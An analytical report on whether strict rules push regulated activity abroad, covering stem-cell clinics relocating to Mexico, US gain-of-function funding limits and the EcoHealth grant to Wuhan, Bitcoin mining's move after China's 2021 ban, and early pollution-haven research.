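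Celltex, a company in Texas, grew stem cells from patients' fat and supplied them to doctors for injection. One of its founders, a surgeon, had given Governor Rick Perry a similar treatment in 2011. In September 2012 the FDA warned Celltex that its cells were an unapproved drug and that it had not fixed problems in its manufacturing. The company stopped supplying American doctors and, from 2013, sent its customers to a hospital in Cancún, Mexico, for the injections.

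This is a clear case of displacement, because the same company offered the same product to the same kind of patient. But only the last step moved to Mexico. Celltex still processed and stored the cells in Texas, so American inspectors could still inspect part of the business. Similarly, Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company, stopped using its cultured cells in the United States after the FDA went to court over them, and a clinic in the Cayman Islands offered the procedure instead.

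Nobody has a reliable count of the patients who travel. Clinics have no duty to report them, and some patients would go even without the rule because treatment abroad is cheaper. The rule has not driven the whole trade out of the United States. In 2016 the bioethicist Leigh Turner and the biologist Paul Knoepfler searched the internet and found 351 American businesses selling stem cell treatments at 570 clinics. Most sold treatments the FDA had never approved. The agency pursued few of them, and from 2017 to 2021 it gave many clinics a grace period to comply. With such a low expected penalty at home, clinics had little reason to pay for a move abroad.

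### What happened to the patients

Doctors have published cases of patients who were harmed after travelling abroad for treatment. An Israeli boy with a rare inherited disease received injections of fetal brain cells in Moscow and later developed tumours in his brain and spine. Tests showed that the growth had come from donated cells. Jim Gass, an American who had survived a stroke, went to clinics in Mexico, China and Argentina for injections. Surgeons in Boston then found a large mass in his spine, made up mostly of another person's cells. The mass left him unable to walk. In 2024 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that three Americans had caught a drug-resistant bacterium after stem cell injections at clinics in Mexico.

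Such reports prove that serious harm happens, but not how often. Medical journals rarely describe patients who get better or who get no benefit. They also leave out many who suffer complications, because the patients' own doctors may never connect an infection with a trip abroad. Researchers don't know how many people had the injections, so they cannot calculate the risk or compare it with the risk at American clinics.

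American clinics have also hurt people. In 2015 three women went blind or nearly blind after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes. A patient's safety depends less on which country the clinic is in than on whether anyone has tested the treatment and inspected the laboratory. The clinic's location becomes more important after an injury, when the patient wants medical records or compensation. The home country also bears part of the harm from treatment abroad, because its hospitals usually treat the complications.

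### A birth by way of Mexico

Another medical team used the same route for a fertility technique called mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. In one form of the technique, doctors remove the chromosomes from a donor's egg, replace them with those from the mother's egg, and fertilise the resulting egg with the father's sperm. The child inherits nearly all of its DNA from its parents but has mostly the donor's mitochondria.

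John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a disease of the nervous system. His team made five embryos, one of which developed normally, and a boy was born in April 2016. Tests on several of the boy's tissues found the faulty DNA in roughly 2 to 9% of his mitochondria, probably too little to make him ill. Zhang told New Scientist that he had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules." The legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano disputed this, arguing that the team had probably broken Mexican regulations on fertility research.

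Since December 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to review any trial in which researchers deliberately make a heritable genetic change to an embryo. No such trial can lawfully start without that review, so the spending limit is in effect a ban.

Zhang's team had prepared the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico for transfer to the mother's womb. In August 2017, the FDA wrote to him that he could not legally carry out such research in the United States or export the embryo without meeting the legal conditions. It also objected that his company was still advertising the technique after promising not to use it in the country. The FDA could make these complaints because the laboratory work took place in the United States, but it sent only a letter, more than a year after the birth. It would have had much less to object to if the team had done everything in Mexico.

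Congress kept renewing the American restriction after the episode, and when a House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, the full committee put it back. Britain's Parliament had allowed mitochondrial replacement under licence in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children using the technique. The doctors had a programme for following the children's development, whereas the parents of the boy in Zhang's case had declined further tests of his mitochondria unless he needed them medically.

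### Florida and Montana

Two American states loosened their rules on unapproved treatments in 2025. Florida now lets doctors treat orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain with stem cell therapies that the FDA has not approved. Doctors must tell patients that the treatment lacks approval, obtain written consent and use cells from a laboratory registered with the FDA. The law excludes cells from aborted fetuses.

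Montana's law covers many more treatments. In 2023 the state allowed patients who are not terminally ill to try experimental drugs. In 2025 it created a licence for clinics to sell drugs that have passed only a Phase 1 trial. These drugs may not work, since Phase 1 trials mainly test safety.

No one has shown that patients' trips abroad changed Florida legislators' votes on loosening the state's stem cell rules. In the statute, the legislators gave reasons such as encouraging medical innovation and obtaining cells ethically. They didn't mention patients leaving the country in that passage, as they should have if those trips had led them to loosen the rules. Advocates of looser rules often argue that Americans already fly to Mexico or Panama for the same injections, so they might as well get them near home. Supporters of a 2017 Texas law on unapproved stem cells for people with severe or terminal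 illness made this argument. But it is an easy argument to make, so its use is weak evidence that travel changed votes.

Montana's supporters talked more about attracting patients and companies to the state. In this, Montana is more like a country opening its ship register to foreign owners than one trying to win back its own fleet. It would host people avoiding the FDA while still being under the FDA's jurisdiction.

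For that reason, neither state could remove the main restriction. A clinic that follows state law can still break federal law. Some clinics had taken a mixture of cells from patients' fat and injected it back into them, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FDA may regulate that mixture as a drug. The two states have removed their own penalties, so a clinic's risk now depends mostly on how often the FDA chooses to act.

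## Did American limits on gain-of-function research push it into foreign laboratories?

American limits on gain-of-function research, like the stem cell rule of 2001, restrict only federal funding. Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus or other pathogen so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. The main fear is that an altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic. An outbreak from a foreign laboratory could reach the United States within weeks, so moving the work abroad would not remove the danger to Americans.

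*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) explains that scientists have several reasons for doing this work. They may adapt a flu virus to mice to test a drug before giving it to people, or look for mutations that would make a wild strain more dangerous. Some experiments edit genes directly. Others use serial passage, in which researchers infect one animal or batch of cells after another, each time with virus from the last, until the virus adapts. Serial passage needs only basic equipment. Researchers often can't predict whether a change will strengthen or weaken a pathogen, so a rule that applies before the experiment has to rely on a forecast of the result.

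### The pause of 2014

The dispute became public in late 2011, when news spread that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. One team worked in Wisconsin and the other in Rotterdam, and NIH had helped fund both. The United States was therefore helping to fund such work abroad before restricting it at home.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new government funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It also asked scientists who already had grants or used private money to stop such work voluntarily. NIH identified roughly 20 affected projects and later let some of them continue.

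The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the US health department (HHS) adopted case-by-case review. The review covers proposed research likely to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful and that could spread widely and cause serious illness in people. HHS can fund projects that pass.

### Which came first, the pause or the Wuhan grant?

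According to a popular account, the pause made this research impossible in the United States, so American officials sent the money and the experiments to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. This account combines three claims: that American money supported the work in Wuhan, that oversight there failed, and that the pause caused the work to move. The first two could be true even if the pause did not push any research abroad.

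The money went through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases that pass from wildlife to people. It received an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed part of it to the Wuhan institute as a "subaward". Most of the dates below come from HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum*, which sets out the case for barring EcoHealth from federal funding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
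| 27 May 2014 | NIH awards the grant and names the Wuhan institute as a partner |
| 1 June 2014 | The project begins |
| 17 October 2014 | The White House announces the pause |
| 28 May 2016 | NIH asks EcoHealth whether its experiments fall under the pause |
| 7 July 2016 | NIH decides that they do not, but sets a limit on virus growth |
| 19 December 2017 | The pause ends |
| 31 May 2019 | The first five years of the grant end |
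| 19 August 2022 | NIH terminates the Wuhan subaward |

The grant began four and a half months before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused it. The project studied bats that live in China, which is a simpler explanation for its location than someone foreseeing a restriction, as Roger Pedersen did before the stem cell rule. The project's public summary, written before the pause, included plans to alter viruses genetically and carry out infection experiments.

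The Wuhan institute received $598,611 from this grant over five years, or about $120,000 a year, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (2023). Its scientists extracted and sequenced genetic material from bat samples. They also combined bat coronaviruses with SARS and MERS viruses, creating hybrids known as chimeras, to study how such viruses might infect people.

Some American money reached Wuhan later. The Wuhan institute received $815,109 from the US Agency for International Development, through EcoHealth, under a subaward that began in October 2014. Wuhan University received $201,221 from the NIH grant, starting in June 2015. But these subawards paid for collecting samples, questioning people who had contact with animals, and detecting viruses, none of which the pause restricted.

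### NIH's decision in 2016

The pause applied to new funding, and NIH releases grant money one year at a time, so a grant that began before the pause could still fall under it. In May 2016, after reading EcoHealth's latest progress report, NIH warned that the pause would cover any gain-of-function work in the coming year and gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether its project included any.

EcoHealth replied that its chimeras were very unlikely to be dangerous. In July NIH agreed that the pause did not apply, for two reasons. The chimeras would take only the gene for the spike protein, which a coronavirus uses to enter cells, from bat viruses distantly related to those that had infected people. Similar chimeras had also been less harmful in published experiments.

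NIH still attached a condition, based partly on an offer from EcoHealth. If any chimera grew more than ten times as much as its parent virus, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send NIH the data. NIH accidentally left the condition out of the grant's 2017 terms. Under the 2018 version, EcoHealth had to notify NIH immediately, and further research might need review under the new HHS system.

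These letters show that NIH applied the pause to work in Wuhan. In 2015, NIH also checked whether the pause covered a grant to a laboratory in Shanghai. A scientist who wanted to keep using federal money would have gained nothing by moving a paused experiment to China. Some comparable work could also stay in the United States. A University of North Carolina team, working with a scientist from the Wuhan institute, had already begun experiments with a bat coronavirus chimera when the pause started. The team reported in 2015 that NIH had reviewed the work and allowed it to continue.

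Some scientists think that NIH interpreted the pause too narrowly and that the Wuhan chimeras were gain-of-function research. If they are right, NIH enforced its rule too weakly, but that would not show that the rule pushed the work abroad.

A paused American project might also have continued in a foreign laboratory with foreign money. To show this, a researcher would have to identify both the project and the laboratory. The records of the EcoHealth grant contain no such case, but they cover only one grant-holder.

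### How oversight failed

The evidence of poor oversight is much stronger. A January 2023 audit by the HHS inspector general, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, found that NIH had identified risks in the research but did not monitor it effectively or act in time.

EcoHealth's report on the year to May 2019 was due that September. NIH did not pursue it for nearly two years, and EcoHealth submitted it in August 2021. The report described an experiment in which a virus may have grown more than ten times as much as its parent virus. EcoHealth should have reported this result immediately. EcoHealth disagreed that the experiment showed enhanced growth, and said it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely described different experiments.

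The Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks might have settled the matter. NIH asked EcoHealth for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded both requests to the institute, but NIH never received the notebooks. In an audit, the inspector general found that EcoHealth had charged $89,171 in unallowable costs to its grants and that NIH had improperly terminated the grant in April 2020, but did not judge the science.

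GAO examined funding for three Chinese institutions and identified seven subawards worth just over $2 million. The total may be higher, because grant-holders do not have to report subawards below $30,000 or money that a subrecipient passes on to someone else. NIH officials told GAO that they had not sought the State Department's help when the Wuhan institute stopped responding. GAO urged NIH to improve its procedures while determining whether it needed new powers, and NIH agreed.

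Not all of these failures happened because the work was abroad. NIH could have overlooked a late report from Ohio just as easily, and the inspector general notes that agencies struggle to supervise domestic subrecipients too. But location did matter for the missing notebooks, because the grant gave NIH a right to see them that no American court could readily enforce in Wuhan.

How COVID-19 began is still unknown. NIH concluded in 2021 that the bat viruses in the funded experiments were too genetically distant from the pandemic virus to have been its source, but it could assess only the experiments it knew about. The origin of the virus doesn't affect whether the pause moved research to Wuhan, because the grant started before the pause. Proof of a laboratory accident would make the failures of oversight far more serious, but NIH would still be at fault for overlooking a missing report for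 almost two years if the virus were shown to have come from animals.

### Can published papers show a shift?

The broadest survey of the field as a whole is by Schuerger and colleagues at Georgetown University, who used a machine-learning classifier to find about 7,000 relevant papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Authors at American institutions contributed to about 53% of them and authors at Chinese institutions to about 21%. Many papers count toward both figures, since American and Chinese institutions formed the most common international partnership.

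These figures can't show whether work left the United States after 2014, because they combine more than 20 years of data. The total could be the same whether the American share fell after the pause, say from 60% to 45%, or never changed.

The survey also covers far more than the pause did. It includes bacteria, fungi and every kind of virus, as well as loss-of-function research, which weakens pathogens and often helps produce vaccines. Loss-of-function results were nearly twice as common as gain-of-function ones. If all of the roughly 20 paused projects had moved abroad and produced five papers each, those papers would make up about 1.4% of the total. The survey leaves out papers in other languages and any work that companies kept secret.

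A better test would follow the approach of Furman and colleagues' stem cell study. It would compare, by country and year, papers on experiments that enhanced influenza, SARS or MERS viruses with papers on similar experiments with viruses the pause did not cover. The comparison should probably stop at the end of 2019, because the pandemic led laboratories everywhere to take up coronavirus research. There might still be too few papers to give a clear answer.

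### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", end funding for such research in countries of concern, including China, and write a new policy within 120 days. NIH and other agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

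The new policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
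- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making an agent resistant to drugs or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the 1918 flu virus

The ban applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious losses to farming or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Work that could have such consequences but only might produce one of the seven outcomes needs review by a new independent board before an agency can fund it. The policy leaves out purely computational work, such as designing a virus with software, unless it involves a country or institution of concern.

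The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, whereas this policy covers any biological agent. The government describes this as a shift from regulating listed agents to regulating according to risk. A list can miss a new danger, but scientists can easily check whether it covers their work.

A second category, "international research of concern", is based on location. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere outside the United States by people or institutions of concern. This applies even to harmless experiments. In other countries with weak oversight, an agency may fund potentially risky research only after assessing the threat and whether the institution can supervise the work. Foreign institutions must meet American safety standards.

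Scientists who discover that their work may fall under the restrictions must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may hold an institution responsible for an employee's violation. Grant-holders must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording matters under the False Claims Act, which can make those who knowingly deceive the government pay three times its losses.

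Much still depends on guidance from each agency. One part of the policy required agencies to issue this guidance within 120 days, by 17 November 2026, while another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps flagged projects paused until its requirements are in place. In early December, it was unclear whether NIH had met the November deadline.

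### Will other countries do the work instead?

Supporters of the ban say some experiments are too dangerous to do anywhere. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the ban as fulfilling a promise to the public to oversee research strictly and openly. The policy also calls for other countries to stop the work, whoever pays for it.

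Critics say the ban covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's ability to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief welcomed the attempt to hold foreign research to American standards, but would rather invest in safer laboratories at home than prohibit useful research. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said it could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

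The projects that agencies have already paused seem to justify Lipsitch's worry. About half of them are on tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

There is little evidence yet on whether foreign laboratories will take up the abandoned work. Several countries have the skills and secure laboratories to do it, and their governments can pay for it. If those governments would have funded the same experiments anyway, the ban will not have caused the work to move abroad. But if a foreign laboratory starts a project because Americans have stopped, the risk will remain and the United States will no longer be able to inspect the work.

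Virologists may find it harder to replace federal money than American stem cell scientists did. Few donors want to pay for making a virus more dangerous, and Florida banned gain-of-function research altogether in 2023. Many virologists may switch to other research, as German stem cell scientists could. Foreign laboratories would then do a larger share of gain-of-function research, even if none of it moved abroad.

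### How far the money reaches

A funding condition can apply to a scientist's work abroad because the scientist has agreed to it. NIH's rules also cover some foreign work that NIH does not pay for. NIH's *Reminder* (2026) defines a "foreign component" as any significant scientific part of a project that takes place abroad, "whether or not grant funds are expended". A grant-holder therefore can't remove part of a project from NIH's oversight by having a partner in Singapore pay for it. Most papers with foreign co-authors involve a foreign component. The EU also attaches conditions to research that it funds abroad.

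The table shows how far the 2026 policy reaches beyond an ordinary federal grant.

| Where the work happens and who pays | Effect of the policy on dangerous gain-of-function research |
|---|---|
| American laboratory, federal grant | Banned |
| Foreign laboratory, federal grant | Banned; in countries of concern, all other life sciences research loses funding too |
| American university with federal life sciences grants, private money for this project | Not banned, but the university must report it every year |
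| American company with no federal money | Not banned; ignoring the safeguards may affect future eligibility |
| Foreign laboratory, no federal money | None, apart from diplomatic encouragement to stop |

According to the policy, stopping this research at every American institution would require a new law. Congress could ban the work in the United States regardless of who pays for it, as Florida has done in the state. But Chinese ministries and European foundations have never accepted NIH's terms, and the United States has no grant to withdraw from them.

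The condition's strength also depends on how much the recipient would lose by breaking it. Five years without federal life sciences money could cost a large American university billions of dollars, so it has good reason to obey even if it thinks detection is unlikely. The Wuhan institute received an average of about $280,000 a year from its two American subawards and also had Chinese state funding. NIH had already stopped the money when it asked for the notebooks, so the institute had little to gain by handing them over.

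## Where did Bitcoin mining go after China banned it, and how did host countries respond?

Bitcoin miners receive no government grants and don't need a regulator's approval for what they produce, so a country that wants to stop mining mostly has to find the machines and switch them off. China began doing this in 2021, when it hosted more mining machines than any other country.

### Why miners can move so easily

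Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. Computers keep its record of payments, and about every ten minutes one of them wins the right to add the next batch and collect new bitcoins and transaction fees. A machine wins by guessing a number that meets a mathematical condition, which it can only find by trial and error. When more machines join, the software makes the number harder to find, so each machine earns less. *Revisiting Bitcoin’s carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in May 2021 about 2.9 million specialised machines were making 160 quintillion guesses a second and using 13 gigawatts of electricity. Miners call this rate of guessing the "hashrate" and measure it in exahashes (quintillions of guesses) per second.

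A Bitcoin miner earns the same reward for a winning guess in Texas as in Xinjiang. Miners have nothing to ship and don't need customers nearby, so the main difference between places is the price of electricity. *Hashrate Index 2024 Year in Review* (Farahani, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that older machines earned only 6 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour after the reward halved in April 2024. A miner earning 7 cents makes money if power costs 5 cents, but should switch off if it costs 9.

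Chinese miners were used to moving for cheaper power. Many spent the dry season in Xinjiang, which runs largely on coal, and trucked their machines to Sichuan when the rains brought cheap hydropower. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 wet season.

Moving a mining machine abroad is harder than changing a ship's flag, because someone has to transport it and find a building with a large power supply. But the owner loses no market by leaving, because a bitcoin works the same wherever it was mined. A country therefore has almost no way to regulate miners abroad by setting conditions on access to its market.

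### The ban and the departure

Inner Mongolia banned mining in March 2021, citing the environment. Other provinces followed in May and June, as the central government's financial stability committee ordered a crackdown. In September national regulators banned mining and all cryptocurrency transactions.

The table shows estimated shares of the world's hashrate. Figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, and later ones from Hashrate Index, part of the mining services company Luxor.

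| Country | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Jan 2022 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.4% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 16.9% | 17.2% |

China's share of global Bitcoin mining had already fallen by almost 30 points before the ban, so the ban cannot explain the whole decline since 2019. Changes in share also exaggerate how much mining moved in the summer of 2021. If China's 46% had vanished, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to about 31% without any new machines. Total hashrate is a better measure, and in the United States it rose from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 the following January, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin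 mining* (2022).

The total computing power used to mine Bitcoin worldwide fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown, as Rauchs (2021) noted in *Geographic shift*. It reached a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June. By 21 December it was back to 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.

Not all of the new mining capacity abroad had moved from China. Bitcoin's average price rose from about $11,000 in 2020 to $47,000 in 2021, which would have encouraged mining everywhere. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) studied imports of mining machines in 45 countries and found that changes in market conditions, mainly the price of Bitcoin, could account for almost exactly the rise in the median country between those years. But the sample excludes Kazakhstan and Russia, two of the places Chinese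 miners were most likely to go. The sudden fall in the world total, followed by rapid growth abroad, is still strong evidence that the ban moved much of the mining. No study has measured how much of the recovery came from relocated machines and how much from new ones.

### How researchers locate a miner

Most miners join "pools", which combine many miners' computing power and share out the rewards. A pool can see its miners' IP addresses, which usually reveal their country. Four pools gave country totals to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which assumed that the rest of the world's miners were distributed across countries in the same way. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, the four pools covered only 32 to 38% of the world's hashrate, and most of them had their roots in China.

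Miners can hide their location by routing their traffic through a server in another country. In August 2021 the Cambridge map put more than 9% of world mining in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining. The map also showed no mining in China in July and August, then 30 exahashes per second in September, more than anyone could have built in secret in a month. The researchers think many Chinese miners had kept working behind foreign servers, then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones, whose faster connections slightly raise earnings. Some of the growth the map showed in other countries that summer may therefore have been hidden Chinese mining.

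Hidden miners still count toward the world total, which researchers can estimate from how quickly miners solve the puzzle. That total can be used to check the map. The map put 44% of mining in China before the crackdown, and by early July the world total had fallen by 45%, as de Vries and colleagues point out. So most Chinese miners probably did switch off at first, even if many soon came back.

Cambridge has since stopped updating its map. Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools, machine sales and the software that runs the machines, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). This avoids relying on IP addresses alone, but outsiders cannot fully check the results because some of the data is private and the company fills gaps with its own estimates. The two sources' different methods may also partly explain differences between their figures, such as the fall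 in China's share from 21% in 2022 to 12% in 2026.

Customs records offer a third method, since machines are harder to disguise than internet traffic. Komaromi and colleagues found that countries' imports of mining machines matched the Cambridge estimates well. But because they used data on exports from China and Hong Kong, they could not estimate how much mining remained in China.

### Did the move make Bitcoin dirtier?

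De Vries and colleagues combined the Cambridge map with each country's mix of power plants and estimated that renewables supplied 41.6% of Bitcoin's electricity in 2020 but only 25.1% in August 2021. Miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower, and many had moved to Kazakhstan, which burns coal in inefficient plants, or to the United States, where gas is a major fuel. Carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour rose 17%, from 478 to 558 grams.

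That figure probably overstates the lasting effect. August 2021 was one of the two months when the map showed no mining in China, and it fell in Sichuan's rainy season, so hidden miners may have been using hydropower that the estimate left out. *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022) compared whole years and found a rise of about 8% between 2020 and 2021. By January 2022, it was only 3% above the 2020 average. Both estimates depend on the Cambridge map, so they share its errors.

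The emissions estimates could also be too low in some places, because they use the average emissions of each area's power plants. New York gets most of its electricity from low-carbon sources, but mining companies there had brought idle fossil-fuel plants back into use, so the average could understate the emissions from mining.

Total emissions depend at least as much on Bitcoin's price. They fell by about 14% between 2021 and September 2022 because lower profits pushed inefficient machines offline. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) draws on a survey of miners, which Cryptonews' *Why Bitcoin is Getting Greener* reports as showing 52% renewable power and 39.8 million tonnes of emissions a year. Cryptonews compares the 52% with a 2022 figure of 37%, but the earlier figure included nuclear power, so "renewable" is probably the wrong word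 for both. Miners working illegally in China are also unlikely to have answered the survey.

### What did the ban achieve?

The ban partly succeeded if its aim was to reduce mining in China. China's share of world mining is about a quarter of what it was in April 2021. Its hashrate has risen from roughly 70 exahashes per second before the ban to about 115, but machines now make far more guesses with the same electricity. Before the ban, Chinese miners probably used nearly 6 gigawatts. If their machines now need 25 joules per trillion guesses, about the limit for making a profit in early 2026, they use about 3 gigawatts. Miners with very cheap or stolen power may still run older machines, so the figure could be higher.

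China has continued to enforce the ban. Its share of Bitcoin mining had risen to 14% in late 2025, TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported amid rumours of police raids in Xinjiang. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that about 400,000 machines there went offline that December.

A second possible aim of the ban was financial control. China limits how much money people can take out of the country, but miners can get around the limit by using electricity to produce bitcoin, which they can sell abroad without going through a bank. Covert miners can still do this, though there are fewer of them. It is unclear how much this weakens the government's control. Komaromi and colleagues found that countries with stricter capital controls imported somewhat more mining machines, but the result was not statistically significant.

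The ban reduced worldwide mining for less than a year. The world's hashrate averaged about 940 exahashes per second in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times its level in May 2021, and *Hashrate Index Roundup (November 9, 2026)* (Farahani, 2026) reports that it has since passed 1,000 again. Mining pays out roughly the same number of bitcoins however many machines take part, so when Chinese miners shut down, miners elsewhere earned more and had a reason to expand.

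All the major manufacturers of mining machines are in mainland China, so China could have slowed mining everywhere by banning exports of the machines, at least until other countries built factories. It did not, and exports surged in 2021 and early 2022 while the government was closing mines at home. This suggests that China cared mainly about what happened inside its borders.

The ban displaced a large amount of mining, and China has kept it in force for more than five years without formally weakening it. Miners could not win a looser rule by threatening to leave, because the government wanted them gone.

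### Kazakhstan's short boom

Kazakhstan borders China and offered miners cheap coal power. Its hashrate peaked at 27 exahashes in October 2021, but by then miners' extra demand was straining the country's old grid, and power cuts followed that winter. In January 2022 the government shut down the internet during violent protests, and the world's hashrate immediately dropped by about 15%. Later that month the grid operator cut off miners' electricity.

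Kazakhstan's government introduced a levy on miners of one tenge (about a quarter of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour in 2022. The next year it switched to a sliding scale, with the highest rates for miners who had the cheapest power. It also raided unregistered mines, rationed electricity for legal ones and required miners to sell some of their coins through exchanges in the country's financial centre. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Philpot, its hashrate had fallen to about 15 exahashes per second and Kazakhstan was no longer among the top ten mining countries. Some machines probably left for Russia or the United States, and others became too old to be worth running.

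### Limits in other host countries

New York, concerned about pollution, passed a law in November 2022 that paused new air permits for two years for fossil-fuel plants that powered mining machines on site. Environmentalists had warned that miners could revive 30 such plants. The law did not apply to miners who bought power from the grid, and a company that wanted to burn gas or coal could build in another state, such as Kentucky, which was offering miners tax breaks.

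Russia legalised mining nationally in 2024, then began banning it in regions short of power. The first bans took effect in January 2025 in six regions of the North Caucasus and four occupied regions of Ukraine, according to *С 15 августа запрет на майнинг начнет действовать еще в трех регионах* (2026) in the government newspaper Российская газета. Southern Irkutsk, a Siberian mining centre, followed that April, and Moscow and its surrounding region in August 2026. Yet *Число майнинговых ферм в России выросло на 8%* (Сергеева, 2026) reports that the number of mining sites in Russia grew by 8% between late July and September, fastest in Krasnodar, which has no ban. The regional bans seem to be moving miners within Russia more than driving them out of the country.

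Several other governments have limited mining:

| Place | Date | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 2019 | Capped the power available to miners at 688 megawatts |
| Ethiopia | Mid-2025 | Froze new power permits, but let approved sites open |
| Norway | 2025 | Turned against new mining facilities |
| British Columbia | October 2025 | Sought a permanent ban on new projects |
| Venezuela | May 2026 | Reaffirmed a nationwide ban, while the state itself kept mining |

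TheEnergyMag (2025) reported British Columbia's plan. Most of these limits restrict growth but don't affect existing miners. Ethiopia's hashrate even rose 35% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, because companies finished sites that the government had already approved.

### A race to the bottom in reverse?

Rules could tighten in one country after another if miners leave each country for the next, overload its grid and provoke new limits there. Kazakhstan fits this pattern well, since its mining boomed as miners left China and its government acted within months of the first power shortages.

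Some of these moves and restrictions are less clearly linked to China's ban. Quebec set its cap two years before the ban, and Russia's own bans began more than three years after it. Ethiopia's boom depended on a huge new dam. Philpot attributes the shifts in early 2026 mainly to the fall in Bitcoin's price, which made older machines unprofitable, and treats policy as a secondary cause.

Some governments are still competing for miners. Kyrgyzstan's parliament approved clearer mining rules in 2025, and the country's hashrate quadrupled in the year to early 2026. The United Arab Emirates and Oman have supported mining with state money. The United States and Russia together host more than half the world's mining, and neither has a national ban. American mining shrank in 2026 because profits were low and companies were converting sites to AI data centres. These earn more from the same power but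 cannot switch off as readily when the grid is short of electricity.

A thousand large mining sites would compete with a host country's homes and factories for electricity and employ few people, whereas Liberia or Panama can register another thousand ships with little effect on their own citizens. Host countries therefore have a reason to tighten their rules whatever their rivals do, but only while power is scarce. In 2026, after much of its mining had gone, Kazakhstan issued a decree that offers miners tax exemptions and provides for mining powered by gas.

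## How often do stricter rules drive hazardous production abroad?

A steelworks, which takes years to replace, is harder to move abroad than Bitcoin mining machines, which can be loaded onto a truck. Economists have spent decades measuring whether pollution rules drive factories abroad, and their work is the best guide to how often ordinary industry relocates.

### The pollution haven hypothesis

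Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* describes the prediction that freer trade will move polluting production from rich countries with strict rules to poor countries with lax ones. Economists distinguish this from the "pollution haven effect", in which a stricter rule displaces some production even though trade barriers stay the same. The effect can be real and still matter much less than wages, energy prices or the location of customers.

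Early researchers found little evidence that stricter rules drive hazardous production abroad. Most compared places at a single point in time, according to the literature review in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022). Such comparisons can hide the effect of strict rules, because countries that have them also tend to have skilled workers, good ports and reliable electricity, which attract heavy industry. Germany has many chemical plants, for example, but its strict rules may still have driven some production abroad. Heavy industry can also lead to stricter rules, because governments often tighten them where pollution is already bad.
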